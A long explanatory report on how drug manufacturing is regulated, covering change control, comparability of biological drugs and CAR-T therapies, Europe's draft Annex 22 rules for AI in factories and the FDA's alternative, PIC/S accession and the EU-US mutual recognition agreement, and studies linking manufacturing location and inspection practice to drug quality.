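Much of the new text concerns change. Under the recommendations, a company assesses what a proposed change could affect, approves it at a suitable level, and afterwards checks whether it worked, using numbers where possible. In one PIC/S example, a factory that tightens its controls after complaints about missing leaflets might then review six months of complaints and process data. Repeatedly extending the deadlines for such work can be a sign that the company lacks control. The recommendations accept different ways of validating a process, provided that they comply with GMP principles.

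The revision of Annex 15 itself is further behind. In February 2026 EMA and PIC/S published a concept paper that would extend the annex to makers of active ingredients and take account of ICH's revised guideline on risk management. *The Annex 15 Revision Is Coming* supports the extension and argues that this sector has too often treated validation as a single project. Consultation on the paper closed on 9 April. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) had set a target of the last quarter of 2026 for the final text, but the drafters revised their timetable in July. PIC/S had not announced a draft by the start of December.

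### Biological drugs and the meaning of "comparable"

The drugs discussed so far are chemicals that a laboratory can identify exactly. Biological drugs are harder to identify exactly because they are made by living cells, which attach sugar chains to the protein in slightly different ways, so even one vial contains a mixture of variants. Small changes in temperature or nutrients alter the mixture, so no manufacturer can guarantee that two batches will contain the same molecules.

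ICH's 2004 guideline Q5E covers comparability after a change to the manufacturing process for a biological drug. The company has to show that the versions made before and after the change are highly similar, though not necessarily identical, and that scientists know enough to predict that any remaining differences will not make the drug less safe or effective. It compares the two versions' structure, purity, biological activity and how they degrade in storage. If those results leave doubt, it may need studies in animals or patients.

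Regulators have accepted some visible differences on this basis. Schiestl and colleagues (2011) tested batches of three well-known biological drugs over several years and found abrupt shifts in their sugar structures, which pointed to changes in manufacturing. All three drugs had stayed on sale with unchanged labels. The researchers worked for a maker of competing copies, which had an interest in showing that original products vary, but few people dispute the measurements.

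The "highly similar" standard also leaves room for regulators to disagree. When Genzyme moved production of Myozyme, an enzyme for a rare muscle disease, from 160-litre to 2,000-litre tanks, the FDA decided in 2008 that the difference in the enzyme's sugars made it a different product. The larger-scale version needed its own approval, which came in 2010 under another name. European regulators accepted the larger scale.

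A comparability assessment can miss a harmful change if the laboratory tests measure the wrong things. In 1998 the maker of Eprex, a drug that stimulates the production of red blood cells, replaced a protein stabiliser with a detergent-like one. Some patients then developed antibodies that attacked both the drug and the body's own version of the hormone, and these patients stopped making red cells. The tests used at the time had not predicted this reaction. Bennett and colleagues (2004) counted 175 reported cases with Eprex between January 1998 and April 2004, compared with 16 for two rival products. The change came before Q5E, and researchers still disagree about the mechanism.

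### One batch for one patient

Cell therapies made from a patient's own cells vary more than any of these. In CAR-T therapy, a hospital collects white blood cells from a cancer patient, and a factory adds a gene that lets the cells recognise the tumour, grows them and sends them back. Each batch treats one person. The starting cells, the most important ingredient, come from someone who is seriously ill and has often had several rounds of chemotherapy, and the company can't replace them with a better lot.

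Validation here focuses on what the company controls. The company can show that the gene transfer, growing conditions and sterile handling work across a range of donors, and then set limits on the result, such as the proportion of living cells. Some of those limits are wide. The approved dose of Kymriah for lymphoma runs from 60 million to 600 million modified cells, a tenfold range that would be unacceptable for a tablet.

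Even so, batches fail at rates that would be alarming in an ordinary factory. In Kymriah's main lymphoma trial, manufacturing failed for 12 of 165 enrolled patients (Schuster et al., 2019). A study in Japan found 30 failures among 408 lymphoma patients, or 7.4%, and the patients whose batches failed had more often received the chemotherapy drug bendamustine (Jo et al., 2023). In the trial of a rival product, Yescarta, manufacturing succeeded for 110 of 111 patients (Neelapu et al., 2017). The figures are hard to compare because the patients and definitions differ, but the process alone plainly does not explain all the failures.

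Some failed batches contain too few cells to use. Others are usable but out of specification, meaning they miss at least one limit. A tablet maker would destroy such a batch, but a patient with weeks to live may have no other treatment, so European GMP guidelines for these therapies allow an exception. The manufacturer evaluates the risk and informs the treating doctor, who may request the product if the patient would otherwise face an immediate significant hazard. American hospitals can use such products under arrangements for unapproved treatments, with the patient's consent.

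The limits themselves may be debatable. The FDA originally required at least 80% of the cells in a commercial Kymriah batch to be alive, although the trials had accepted 70%. Rossoff and colleagues (2021) compared children with leukaemia who received out-of-specification Kymriah with others whose batches met the specification, and found no loss of safety or efficacy. Doctors had chosen which patients received the out-of-specification cells, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the suspicion that the tighter limit excluded useful batches.

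### The draft annex on AI

GMP has therefore adapted considerably to accommodate variable products, but European and PIC/S inspectors were much stricter when they drafted rules for AI. Their draft covers AI that a drug company uses in its factory, for example to spot cracked vials, and does not address how an AI company trains a chatbot to be safe. It is still a useful case because experts in writing GMP had to decide which properties of a trained model they could regulate.

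PIC/S's July 2025 draft of *Annex 22* covers models in "critical" uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are both static, meaning they don't keep learning during use, and deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. Other models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", so the draft specifically excludes generative AI and large language models from these uses. Companies may use them for less critical work if qualified people are responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

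The vial inspector illustrates the requirements for permitted models. An expert in the process first describes what the camera will see, including rare defects, and divides the vials into subgroups such as cracks, particles and faulty caps. The company sets acceptance criteria before it tests the model. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to know how many cracks its human inspectors miss. Drapeau (2026) observes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organisations have never measured this.

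The people who train the model must never have had access to the test images. The company keeps those images in one controlled store, logs access to them and records how many times it has used them. If a small firm can't separate its staff completely, someone who may have seen the test images can work on training only alongside a colleague who has not. The test set and each subgroup must be large enough for "adequate statistical confidence", but no figure is specified. By the arithmetic used for batches, a model would have to detect all of 59 cracked vials to show a miss rate below 5%, and all of 299 to show one below 1%.

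During testing, the system records which features of an image led to each decision, so a reviewer can check that the model rejected a vial because of a crack and not a reflection. When the model's confidence is very low, the company should consider having it mark the vial "undecided". Once the model is in use, the company monitors its performance and inputs, and evaluates whether any change, even to the lighting, requires a retest.

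Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 of Europe's draft Annex 22 let a company test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The company must then monitor that person's performance as it would any other manual process, and may have to review every output. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* says the monitoring is the harder part, because most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

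### Industry's objections and the workshop

The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026). ISPE, a professional society of pharmaceutical engineers, asked regulators to change the limit to deterministic and fixed models so that companies could use learning and probabilistic models in critical work. Industry associations repeated the request at a meeting in February 2026, and regulators replied that they had no position yet. By April, *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) had reported that a main theme of the comments was opposition to a categorical ban on particular technologies.

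O'Connell (2026) interviewed Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' working group, in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*. Cuddy said the drafters had to decide whether to stop asking if a model is deterministic and instead ask how it affects the product and the patient, and how far a company can reduce the risk.

EMA put the question to experts on 30 June 2026 and reviewed their answers in a closed session the next day. In its workshop announcement, *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, and what validation of an adaptive model would consist of. It asked whether guardrails, meaning filters and checks around a model, can reliably catch invented data, whether they keep working after someone updates the model, and what evidence would justify relying on them. It also asked whether there are critical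 decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough, and how a company can audit a model that runs on a supplier's computers.

The regulator asking these questions has not settled its view, and the answers came largely from those with an interest in a more permissive rule. In EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), people from industry and professional associations lead all six topics. Validation has the longest presentation, at 75 minutes.

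EMA promised a report on the experts' input, but its event page still lists the report as forthcoming. EMA planned to give the European Commission a final text of Annex 22 by the end of 2026, and its inspectors were scheduled to meet on 25 and 26 November. Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft on 4 November, and PIC/S had not announced its adoption by 1 December. As of early December 2026, the exclusion of generative AI is therefore a published proposal that is not in force and that its drafters are reconsidering.

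### Whether validation requires determinism

The biological cases are strong evidence against making determinism a general condition for validation. No regulator asks for two identical batches of an antibody. Companies have to show that the variation stays within limits that matter to patients, and the cell therapies show that those limits can be wide when the alternative is worse. Drapeau adds that potency tests using living cells also give somewhat different results each time, which laboratories manage with acceptance criteria and monitoring.

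GMP also relies on people, who are not deterministic. Klimas's *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output in a Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP)* proposes to qualify probabilistic AI the way the Knapp test qualifies machines that inspect injectable drugs, and to requalify it periodically. In the Knapp test, human inspectors examine the same set of vials many times, which gives each vial a probability of rejection. In the usual version, vials that people reject at least 70% of the time form a "reject zone", and a machine must on average reject those vials at least as often as people do. If people reject them 85% of the time and the machine 88%, the machine passes, although it misses them 12% of the time.

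The analogy is good, but it leaves out how errors cluster. A tired inspector misses cracks for one shift, while the same model in 20 factories may miss the same kind of crack in all of them. Klimas concedes that AI failures can be more abrupt and more systemic than human ones. Text is even harder to assess than vials, because an impurity of 0.39% is a measurable distance from its limit, whereas a fluent but false sentence may not show how close the model came to writing a true one.

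The best measurements of inconsistency come from the neighbouring field of medical devices. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) asked seven commercial models, each through two routes, to judge whether public documents on blood glucose meters met particular requirements. Each of the 14 combinations received the same 70 requests five times on each of two days. In 12 of them, the verdict changed on at least one request. Within a single day, the number of requests with a changed verdict ranged from 0 to 18. One model found the same requirement satisfied in one run and not satisfied in the next, citing different studies in the same document.

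Suzuki's results also undermine the reasoning behind the European exclusion. He ran an openly available language model on his own hardware, with software that stops other users' requests from affecting the arithmetic, and all 700 outputs were identical. On a busy server, the software increased processing time by 18%. A generative model can therefore meet the draft's definition of deterministic, and regulators need another reason if they still want to exclude it. Suzuki, whose company built the system, says identical output is not enough for validation, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

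That happened, in effect, at a company that Pharmaceutical Online's columnist advised. An AI tool classified the seriousness of factory incidents, and quality staff approved each classification. A later review found that the tool had rated every incident at one site as medium or low, though some were high-risk. The tool had been trained on data from a factory making sterile products and looked for words such as "sterile", which rarely came up at a site that only packaged drugs. Comparing a few months of results by site exposed the problem, and continued verification is meant to provide this kind of check. Feeding the tool the same report twice would not have revealed the error.

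Determinism does make the effects of an update easier to detect. If a deterministic model answers the same request differently after an update, the update caused the change. With a variable model, staff must repeat the request many times to distinguish the update's effect from ordinary variation. Manufacturers of biological products already need this kind of repeated testing whenever they compare a product before and after a change. A short comparison can mislead. Two of Suzuki's combinations gave consistent verdicts on every request for a whole day, then changed one or two of those verdicts the next day.

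Other features of commercial language models bother Drapeau more than their randomness does. A drug company usually can't see what such a model was trained on, so it can't prove that its test cases were absent from the training data. The supplier may change the model without telling anyone. A model's explanation of its answer is also generated text, and may not describe how the model reached that answer. Biological drugs offer no precedent for a manufacturer knowing so little about its own process. On this evidence, a workable rule would focus on what the company knows and controls, and treat determinism as one helpful property among others.

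### The FDA's alternative

The FDA took a different approach in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft describes how to assess whether a model is credible for a stated context of use, meaning its role in answering a particular question, rather than sorting models by type.

The company works through seven steps. It defines the question and the context of use, then assesses the risk. The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The company then plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate. If it isn't, the company can add other evidence, test more rigorously, introduce controls, change the model, or give up on that use.

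One of the FDA's examples is a camera system that uses an AI model to check the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could have serious consequences. But the company also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so it does not rely on the model alone and needs less evidence that the model is reliable.

This is closer to how regulators treat biological drugs, and it would let a probabilistic model qualify for one task and fail for another. It is also harder to apply uniformly, because whether a model is credible enough for its role is a judgement, and two authorities might judge differently, as they did over Myozyme. Determinism is hard to prove, since outputs that match today may differ tomorrow, but it means the same thing to every inspector, and a single pair of different outputs from the same input disproves it.

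The two approaches may be converging. In 2026 the EMA and FDA jointly issued *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development*, which include a clear context of use and validation in proportion to risk. Two FDA staff serve in the group drafting Annex 22, according to Potter in *Innovating Regulation*. People remain responsible under both approaches. Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a company that had used AI-generated specifications and master production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

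### How little the draft says about training

The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* describes Annex 22 as setting requirements for the selection, training and validation of models, with an emphasis on the quality of training data. The annex contains very little on how to train a model. It requires qualified staff who cooperate, documentation even when a supplier did the training, and strict separation between training and test data. It has no requirements for choosing training examples, ordering the steps of training or showing that a second run would produce an equally good model. O'Connell reports that most of the comments request a section on training data and bias, and Cuddy agreed that companies want clearer expectations.

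Drug inspectors normally distrust tests of the finished product and examine the process that made it. Here they did nearly the reverse, which is reasonable for a model that inspects vials. The task is narrow, the company can photograph thousands of vials and have experts label them, and testing the model does not destroy it. A drug company that buys its model may also have no access to the training process.

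Annex 22's rule that test data be kept separate from training data would transfer to AI developers more easily than the rest of the annex. An inspector could check the access logs, the count of how often the company used each test set and the names of the staff involved, without learning anything about the model's design. But the rule works only if someone knows what data the model was trained on. A drug company that rents a language model does not know this, though the model's developer might.

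## How national inspectorates came to accept one another's inspections

Even when countries use nearly the same guide, a factory that exports tablets to 30 of them could in principle receive inspectors from all 30, each checking the same batch records. Before an authority cancels its own visit, it has to trust that a foreign inspector would notice and report what its own inspectors would. PIC/S tries to justify that trust by examining inspectorates before it admits them, but its members remain free to ignore one another's findings. A mutual recognition agreement goes further by committing authorities, at treaty level, to accept one another's inspections.

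### From a treaty to a scheme

The 1970 Convention was an early agreement on recognising foreign inspections. According to PIC/S's *2023 Annual Report* (2024), countries under the Convention exchanged whatever information an importing country needed to recognise an inspection in the manufacturer's country. The Convention came into force in 1971 and eventually covered 18 countries.

Under European law, individual EU countries could not sign agreements with the countries that wanted to join the Pharmaceutical Inspection Convention, according to Wikiwand's *Pharmaceutical Inspection Convention and Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme*. This stopped the Convention's growth. The Co-operation Scheme of 1995 avoided the problem because its parties are inspectorates rather than states. The Convention still exists, and the same committee and secretariat run both.

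The scheme shows that dozens of authorities will submit to examination without any legal duty to one another. This history doesn't establish that non-binding arrangements work better than treaties, because the inspectorates made theirs non-binding to get around a legal obstacle, and three years later the EU itself signed a binding agreement with the United States.

PIC/S is also cheap to run. It spent about 1.27 million Swiss francs in 2022, and each member's fee for 2024 was 10,400 francs. Member authorities lend the people who carry out the assessments, and the committee of members makes all its decisions unanimously.

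On 2 November 2026, at a meeting in Istanbul, the committee adopted the first revision of the scheme's founding text since 2019, with immediate effect. The scheme remains non-binding. According to PIC/S, the main changes put public health at the centre of the scheme's mission, give more weight to training and to reliance (an authority's use of another's inspection findings in reaching its own decision), and create a separate membership category for participating organisations. They also clarify which powers belong to the committee, the smaller executive bureau and the secretariat, and update the rules on accounts and auditing.

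### How an inspectorate joins

PIC/S examines inspectorates rather than factories. Its *Guidelines for Accession to the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme* (2025) describe mutual confidence as the basis of the arrangement and state that this confidence can come only from inspectorates' thorough knowledge of one another's systems and personal contact between inspectors.

An authority may start with a voluntary trial stage of up to two years, in which PIC/S identifies where the authority's system falls short of the requirements. PIC/S's *Pre-Accession* warns that this is not consultancy, and PIC/S does not check later whether the authority has closed the gaps.

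The application begins with a questionnaire and a self-assessment against 78 indicators, with supporting documents mostly in English. Applicants in 2025 paid 24,000 francs. If several bodies share responsibility for GMP in a country, they must apply together and state what each one does.

Most of the indicators test the authority's laws, powers, staff and procedures. In a guide for auditors, PIC/S (2020) explains what evidence to look for. The law should let inspectors enter a factory at any reasonable time, take samples, copy documents and seize suspect drugs. The authority should have a written policy on conflicts of interest. Drugs made only for export must meet the same standards as drugs for the home market, or equivalent ones. That last indicator matters to foreign authorities because a country could otherwise protect its own patients and neglect patients abroad. PIC/S classes the areas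 covered by 48 of the indicators as critical.

The committee then appoints a rapporteur from a member authority, and one or more co-rapporteurs, to review the papers and question the applicant. Once they are satisfied with the file, an audit team visits. The team checks whether the applicant follows its written procedures and accompanies its inspectors on at least two inspections of drug or ingredient factories. The auditors are assessing the inspectors rather than the factory, so if a seal is damaged, their concern is whether the inspector notices it. At a closing meeting, the two sides discuss any differences in how they interpret GMP.

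The team reports its findings, recommends acceptance or rejection, and lists the corrective actions it expects. PIC/S may send auditors back to check these actions, and the authority has to keep reporting its progress even after it joins. A sub-committee on compliance must endorse the report. Every member must consent to the final decision, so any member can block an applicant.

The process should take no more than six years from when the application is accepted. The committee can pause this period for up to 12 months, for example if the country passes new legislation, and can freeze an application during a war or pandemic. PIC/S's *Accession Procedure* attributes the slowness to translation, reforms at the inspectorate, and a committee that meets only twice a year. It also mentions the time local manufacturers need to comply with the guide, so the state of the factories matters indirectly.

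Some applications fail. Armenia's medicines centre completed its application in April 2018. In November 2023, after a change in the law, updated documents and a review by two rapporteurs, the committee told it to work on a new application with the country's other GMP authorities.

### Reassessing the members

Since 2000, PIC/S has periodically reassessed its members against the same requirements it applies to applicants. The EU audits its own national inspectorates with the same tools, and PIC/S and the EU treat each other's audits as equivalent, which avoids much duplication. EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026) lists nine on-site audits under the EU programme in 2025.

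PIC/S reassesses experienced authorities too. In 2023 it was reassessing the authorities of Japan, South Korea and the United States, and it combined its assessment of the FDA with an EU audit. But reassessment is slow. PIC/S and South Africa's authority had postponed the authority's reassessment several times since 2019, and at the end of 2023 they still had no date for the visit. Other authorities may therefore be relying on an assessment that is many years old.

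### Jordan, China and Russia

Jordan's drug authority finished the trial stage at the end of 2020 and submitted a complete application in January 2021. PIC/S appointed auditors from Denmark, Hungary and Brazil that September, then postponed their visit until Jordan's official control laboratory had gone through accreditation. The visit took place in April 2025. The committee voted unanimously to admit Jordan in November, and on 1 January 2026 it became the 57th member. The process took four years and ten months from complete application to vote. Saudi Arabia, which applied in February 2020, took a little over three years.

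China's National Medical Products Administration applied for the trial stage in September 2021 (PIC/S, 2021) and for membership on 22 September 2023. The committee accepted it as an applicant that November and appointed a French rapporteur (PIC/S, 2023). The agency represents all the Chinese authorities involved in GMP, including provincial ones, so the auditors have an unusually large system to assess. CCFDIE's *NMPA Becomes the Applicant for PIC/S* (2023), from a Chinese centre for international exchange on food and drugs, presents membership as a way to improve the country's inspections and develop its inspectors. By mid-November 2026, halfway through the six years, PIC/S had announced no decision on China, and its announcements left unclear whether the auditors had visited.

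Four Russian bodies submitted a complete joint application to PIC/S in December 2020. PIC/S froze it in 2022 because the war in Ukraine had made it unsafe or impossible for auditors to travel to Russia. The rule that allows a freeze dates from April 2022, less than two months after the invasion, although the pandemic had also given PIC/S a reason to want such a rule. The application was still frozen at the end of 2023, and PIC/S announced no resumption between January and mid-November 2026. A freeze can last at most six years.

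The official reason for the freeze is practical and sound, since PIC/S can't assess an inspectorate without watching it work. But Ukraine is a member, so Russia would need Ukraine's consent to join. China would likewise need the consent of Taiwan's authority, which is a member under the name Chinese Taipei. Political hostility doesn't always keep inspectorates out of the same scheme, though, since those of Iran, Israel and the United States are all members.

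### The agreement between the EU and the United States

The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998, with an annex on relying on each other's GMP inspections. EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) reports that they never fully implemented the annex, but does not explain why. Two of the world's most experienced regulatory systems therefore went almost two decades without fully relying on each other's inspections, despite having a signed agreement and similar rules.

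A new annex replaced the old one in 2017. The US Trade Representative signed it in Washington on 19 January, and the EU's trade commissioner signed it in Brussels on 1 March. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017) contains the text, which commits the two sides to less than the word "recognition" suggests. The EU had to decide whether the FDA was "equivalent", and the FDA had to decide whether each European authority was "capable", but neither term requires identical procedures. Accepting an inspection document means only "to rely on the factual findings" in it. If Italian inspectors report a torn filter, the FDA accepts that the filter was torn and decides for itself what to do about the drug.

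The assessments drew heavily on audits that the other side could observe. For each European inspectorate, the FDA required a report from the EU's own audit programme and three months' notice of the audit so that it could attend. The inspectorate's file also contained four inspection reports, the training records of the inspectors who carried them out, a questionnaire on conflicts of interest and a list of the country's factories. The FDA then judged the inspectorate on seven criteria, including whether it had enough resources, whether its inspectors could recognise practices that might harm patients, and whether it had the means to act on their findings.

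Recognition would start on 1 November 2017 only if the FDA had assessed at least eight authorities by then, and the annex would lapse on 15 July 2019 if the FDA had received every file on time but had not finished assessing them all. The FDA had assessed eight by the first date: those of Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, then still an EU member. It recognised the last authority for human medicines, Slovakia's, on 11 July 2019, four days before the second deadline.

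Some recognitions covered only certain products. FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* limits Slovakia's to factories that make a single active ingredient by chemical synthesis, for drugs taken by mouth. Malta's excludes sterile drugs, biological products and highly potent drugs. Slovakia was the last EU member state to be recognised, and its recognition changed import testing throughout the EU. Until then, the Qualified Person at an importing company was responsible for having each batch of American medicine tested again on arrival. From 11 July 2019, the importer could rely on tests done in the United States. The published documents don't show whether the deadline or this commercial benefit influenced the FDA's decision on Slovakia.

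Veterinary medicines took longer. The two sides brought them into the agreement on 30 May 2023, when the EU recognised the FDA and the FDA recognised the authorities of 16 EU countries. The FDA completed the remaining assessments on 29 May 2026, and EU importers could then stop retesting American veterinary medicines as well.

The main obligation covers factories on the two sides' own territory. For factories elsewhere, such as in India, each side "may" accept the other's findings under the annex. The EU's inspectors piloted this, and since 1 October 2025 the national authorities have been able to use FDA reports on factories outside the two territories to postpone an inspection they would normally make while assessing an application. They decide based on the risk in each case. EMA encourages companies to submit the FDA's reports themselves, early in the process.

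Both sides keep the right to inspect any factory in the other's territory. They have agreed that such inspections should be exceptional, and the visiting authority must give written notice and let the local authority join in. Either side can also reject a particular document, if it gives reasons, or suspend its recognition of an authority. To stay recognised, a European authority must be audited every five to six years. If six years pass without an audit, the FDA may carry out its own.

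### What the agreement leaves out

Several kinds of product are still outside the agreement's operation.

| Product | Position in June 2026 | Reason in the published documents |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines for people, and medicines derived from human plasma | Named in the annex, but awaiting a joint decision | None |
| Medicines for clinical trials | Named in the annex, but awaiting a joint decision | The FDA does not routinely inspect their manufacture |
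| Advanced therapies, such as CAR-T cells | Not included | None |
| Human blood, plasma, tissues and organs | Excluded by the annex | None |
| Veterinary immunological products, such as animal vaccines | Excluded by the annex | None |

Under the annex, the two sides had until July 2022 to consider including vaccines and plasma products. They did so, and the FDA decided to look at the question again in July 2025. EMA reports that work on including these products continued during 2025, but as of June 2026 they were still not covered. The closest thing to an explanation is an instruction to take account of experience from joint inspections, which suggests that the two sides wanted more practice working together but doesn't identify their concerns.

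Variability is a plausible explanation, but it seems incomplete. The list consists largely of biological materials, including the highly variable CAR-T cells, and the FDA's partial recognition of Malta also leaves out biological products. However, the agreement has covered antibodies and other biotechnology medicines from the start, although these vary between batches too, and it covers allergy products and many herbal medicines. The FDA's recognition of Malta also excludes highly potent drugs, which can be chemically simple but are dangerous if a trace gets into the next product.

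The consequences of a mistake may matter more than product variability. Healthy children receive vaccines, and plasma from one infected donor can contaminate a product made from thousands of donations. Each side may also have too few specialised inspectors to spare for the assessments. All three explanations are guesses, but the evidence rules out the simplest version of the variability theory, that regulators recognise foreign inspections only for products that come out the same every time.

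### How much authorities rely on one another

PIC/S membership gives an authority access to colleagues and information but no right to have its inspections accepted. A PIC/S guidance document in force since June 2018 describes how an authority can replace a foreign visit with a desk assessment. The authority reads another regulator's inspection report or certificate and decides whether a visit is still needed. PIC/S stresses that this is voluntary.

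Members collected statistics in 2019 and 2020 on how often they relied on one another's reports instead of inspecting, and PIC/S concluded that they waive over 7,000 inspections a year. That saves a lot of travel, but it is hard to tell how much duplication remains, because twenty authorities could each have waived a visit to the same factory and the authorities did the counting themselves. The statistics also showed that some members do not rely on other members' reports at all.

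PIC/S then asked its members what was stopping them, and 35 replied. The main barrier was national law, which may require an authority to send its own inspectors even when it is convinced that a foreign inspection was sound. Members also mentioned language, missing information, having no named contact, and differences in the scope and frequency of inspections and the format of certificates. The working group that ran the survey believes that all of these barriers can be overcome. If so, the remaining work is mostly legislative and administrative, but authorities may find it easier to blame a statute than to say in a survey that they distrust a fellow member.

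More recent evidence is mixed. A separate programme lets regulators share information about inspections of companies that make active ingredients. RAPS's *EMA reports on international API inspection sharing effort* describes the regulators as strongly committed to sharing their inspection plans, but reports only moderate progress on sharing inspection reports. Joint inspections fell by half from the previous period. EFPIA's *Annual Regulatory GMP/GDP Inspection Survey*, with data for 2025, reports that reliance is advancing but on-site inspections remain the norm. EFPIA represents large drug companies, which would like fewer inspections, and one stated aim of its survey is to promote reliance.

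PIC/S says it wants one inspection per site that would satisfy every regulator, but after more than 50 years of cooperation, regulators are still some way from that goal.

### Why acceptance became possible

Some of the conditions that helped inspectorates accept one another's inspections are documented. The stated purposes of the 2017 annex are trade and better use of inspectors, and ending retesting saved importers money directly. Governments competing over AI may have no comparable trade to protect. Inspectors from different countries had also trained together and audited one another with a common checklist. Secrecy was an obstacle because an inspection report can reveal how a company makes its product. In August 2017 the FDA signed a commitment that lets it share confidential inspection information, including trade secrets, with the EU. Without such terms, European inspectors would have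 had to rely on reports with the most useful passages blacked out.

We can only guess which of these conditions was decisive. The promise of fewer duplicate inspections was not enough, because the 1998 agreement also offered it and failed. By the second attempt, the FDA had joined PIC/S (in 2011), Congress had given it an explicit power to recognise foreign inspections (in 2012), and the EU had an audit programme that American officials could observe. Any of these changes, or all of them together, might have made the difference, and there is no comparable pair of regulators for which only one was missing. It is also unclear whether authorities came to trust one another by watching one another work, or allowed the observation because they already trusted one another.

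Authorities choose when to apply for PIC/S membership. Kazakhstan, for example, finished its trial stage in 2017 and did not apply until March 2025. PIC/S advises applicants that don't understand its requirements to go through the trial stage first, and it normally rejects applicants that run out of time. Its members are therefore mostly authorities that expected to pass and could spend years preparing. Their success does not show that a country with few inspectors, or a government that doesn't want foreign officials examining its agencies, could also join.

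Two inspectorates can agree and both be wrong. A shared guide, checklist and training programme make inspectors more consistent, but may also lead them all to overlook the same thing. Observed inspections offer some protection, because the audit team usually comes from several countries. But the applicant helps plan the visit, and its inspectors know the auditors are watching.

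## Whether inspected processes yield good medicines: outcome studies and failures

Inspectorates that trust one another may still approve factories that make bad drugs. Few researchers have managed to test this, which requires linking patients' outcomes to the factories that made their drugs. Patients rarely know which factory made their tablets, and the FDA treats that information as confidential. The evidence consists of a few observational studies, in which nobody assigned drugs or inspections at random, and a larger number of reports on particular disasters.

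### Place of manufacture and serious side effects

About 90% of American prescriptions are for generic drugs, cheaper copies of brand-name medicines. Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?*, compared reports of harm from generics made in different countries. Ball (2025), a co-author, explained in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* that they identified the factories through a public database of drug labels that contains plant identifiers.

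The researchers matched drugs exactly on active ingredient, dosage form and route of administration, so they would compare an Indian metformin tablet only with other metformin tablets. The Medical Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks* reports a sample of 1,284 drugs from emerging economies, 93% of them Indian, and 1,159 from advanced economies. For each drug, the researchers counted reports to the FDA of serious events such as hospitalisation, disability and death.

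Drugs from emerging economies had 54% more of these reports, after adjustment for sales volume and other factors. Older generics, which have the lowest profit margins, accounted for the whole difference. A press release from the Kelley School of Business, where Ball works, describes the 54% as a comparison of India with the United States, but the sample includes so few other countries that the distinction hardly matters.

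American law holds a factory in Hyderabad that supplies the US market to the same GMP rules as one in New Jersey. If the result is right, these shared rules have not made the drugs equal in quality.

The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents large manufacturers, replied that the FDA's database shows associations and cannot prove causes. According to the Deccan Herald, it added that the researchers acknowledge that some reports lack medical confirmation and that another illness may have caused the event. Ball answers that random errors in the data would tend to hide a difference, not create one. He is right about random errors, but errors or differences that affect one group of drugs more than the other, which statisticians call confounding, could create a false one.

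A hypothetical example shows how much confounding by age it would take to produce a large difference between equally safe versions of a drug. Suppose that both versions cause 10 serious events per 100,000 younger patients and 30 per 100,000 older ones. If 25% of the American version's users are older, the overall rate among its users will be 15 per 100,000. If 65% of the Indian version's users are older, their overall rate will be 23 per 100,000, or 53% higher. If only 35% of the Indian version's users are older, the difference will be 13%.

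An imbalance as large as the first seems unlikely for identical prescriptions, since patients usually get whichever version the pharmacy has in stock. Smaller imbalances in age, illness and tendency to report side effects could still add up. Manufacturing probably explains part of the difference, but 54% is a poor estimate of its share. The study can't identify which part of manufacturing is responsible. The researchers, quoted by South First, want the FDA to investigate with its own, much more detailed data.

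### Announced and unannounced inspections

Noh and colleagues suspect that the way the FDA inspects is one cause. Its inspectors have almost always arrived unannounced at American factories but generally gave foreign ones up to 12 weeks' notice, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Drug Safety* adds that inspectors abroad have relied on translators supplied by the factory. *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025) gives the agency's reasons for the notice, which include arranging visas, travel and site access, and making sure that the right records and staff are available. These difficulties are real, but 12 weeks' notice also gives a factory time to hide poor conditions or falsify records.

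In March 2022 the FDA began a pilot of unannounced inspections in India and China, counting inspections with up to 72 hours' notice as unannounced. Ball and his co-authors compared the pilot's inspections of Indian factories with earlier, announced inspections of the same factories. The pilot inspections had nearly 250% higher odds of resulting in the worst classification, "official action indicated", which means that an inspection found problems serious enough to justify regulatory action.

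A 250% increase in the odds means a smaller percentage increase in the probability. In fiscal year 2019, 13% of all FDA drug inspections ended in the worst classification, which is odds of 13 to 87. If Indian factories had started at that rate, odds 3.5 times as high would raise it to about 34%. Their actual starting rate may have been different.

Comparing each factory with itself controls for whatever stays constant, such as its location and owner, but not for changes over time. The pandemic fell between many of the earlier inspections and the later ones, and standards may have slipped in the meantime. The number of inspectors also changed. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) reports that the FDA sends two people on each unannounced pilot inspection, for safety, whereas most earlier foreign inspections had one. Two inspectors would presumably find more problems than one, even if the factory had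 notice.

The pilot could provide a better comparison because it also includes announced inspections. The FDA plans about 250 of each kind. By May 2024, it had started 94 unannounced and 20 announced inspections in India, but only 16 unannounced and 12 announced inspections in China. It expected the final evaluation to take several more years.

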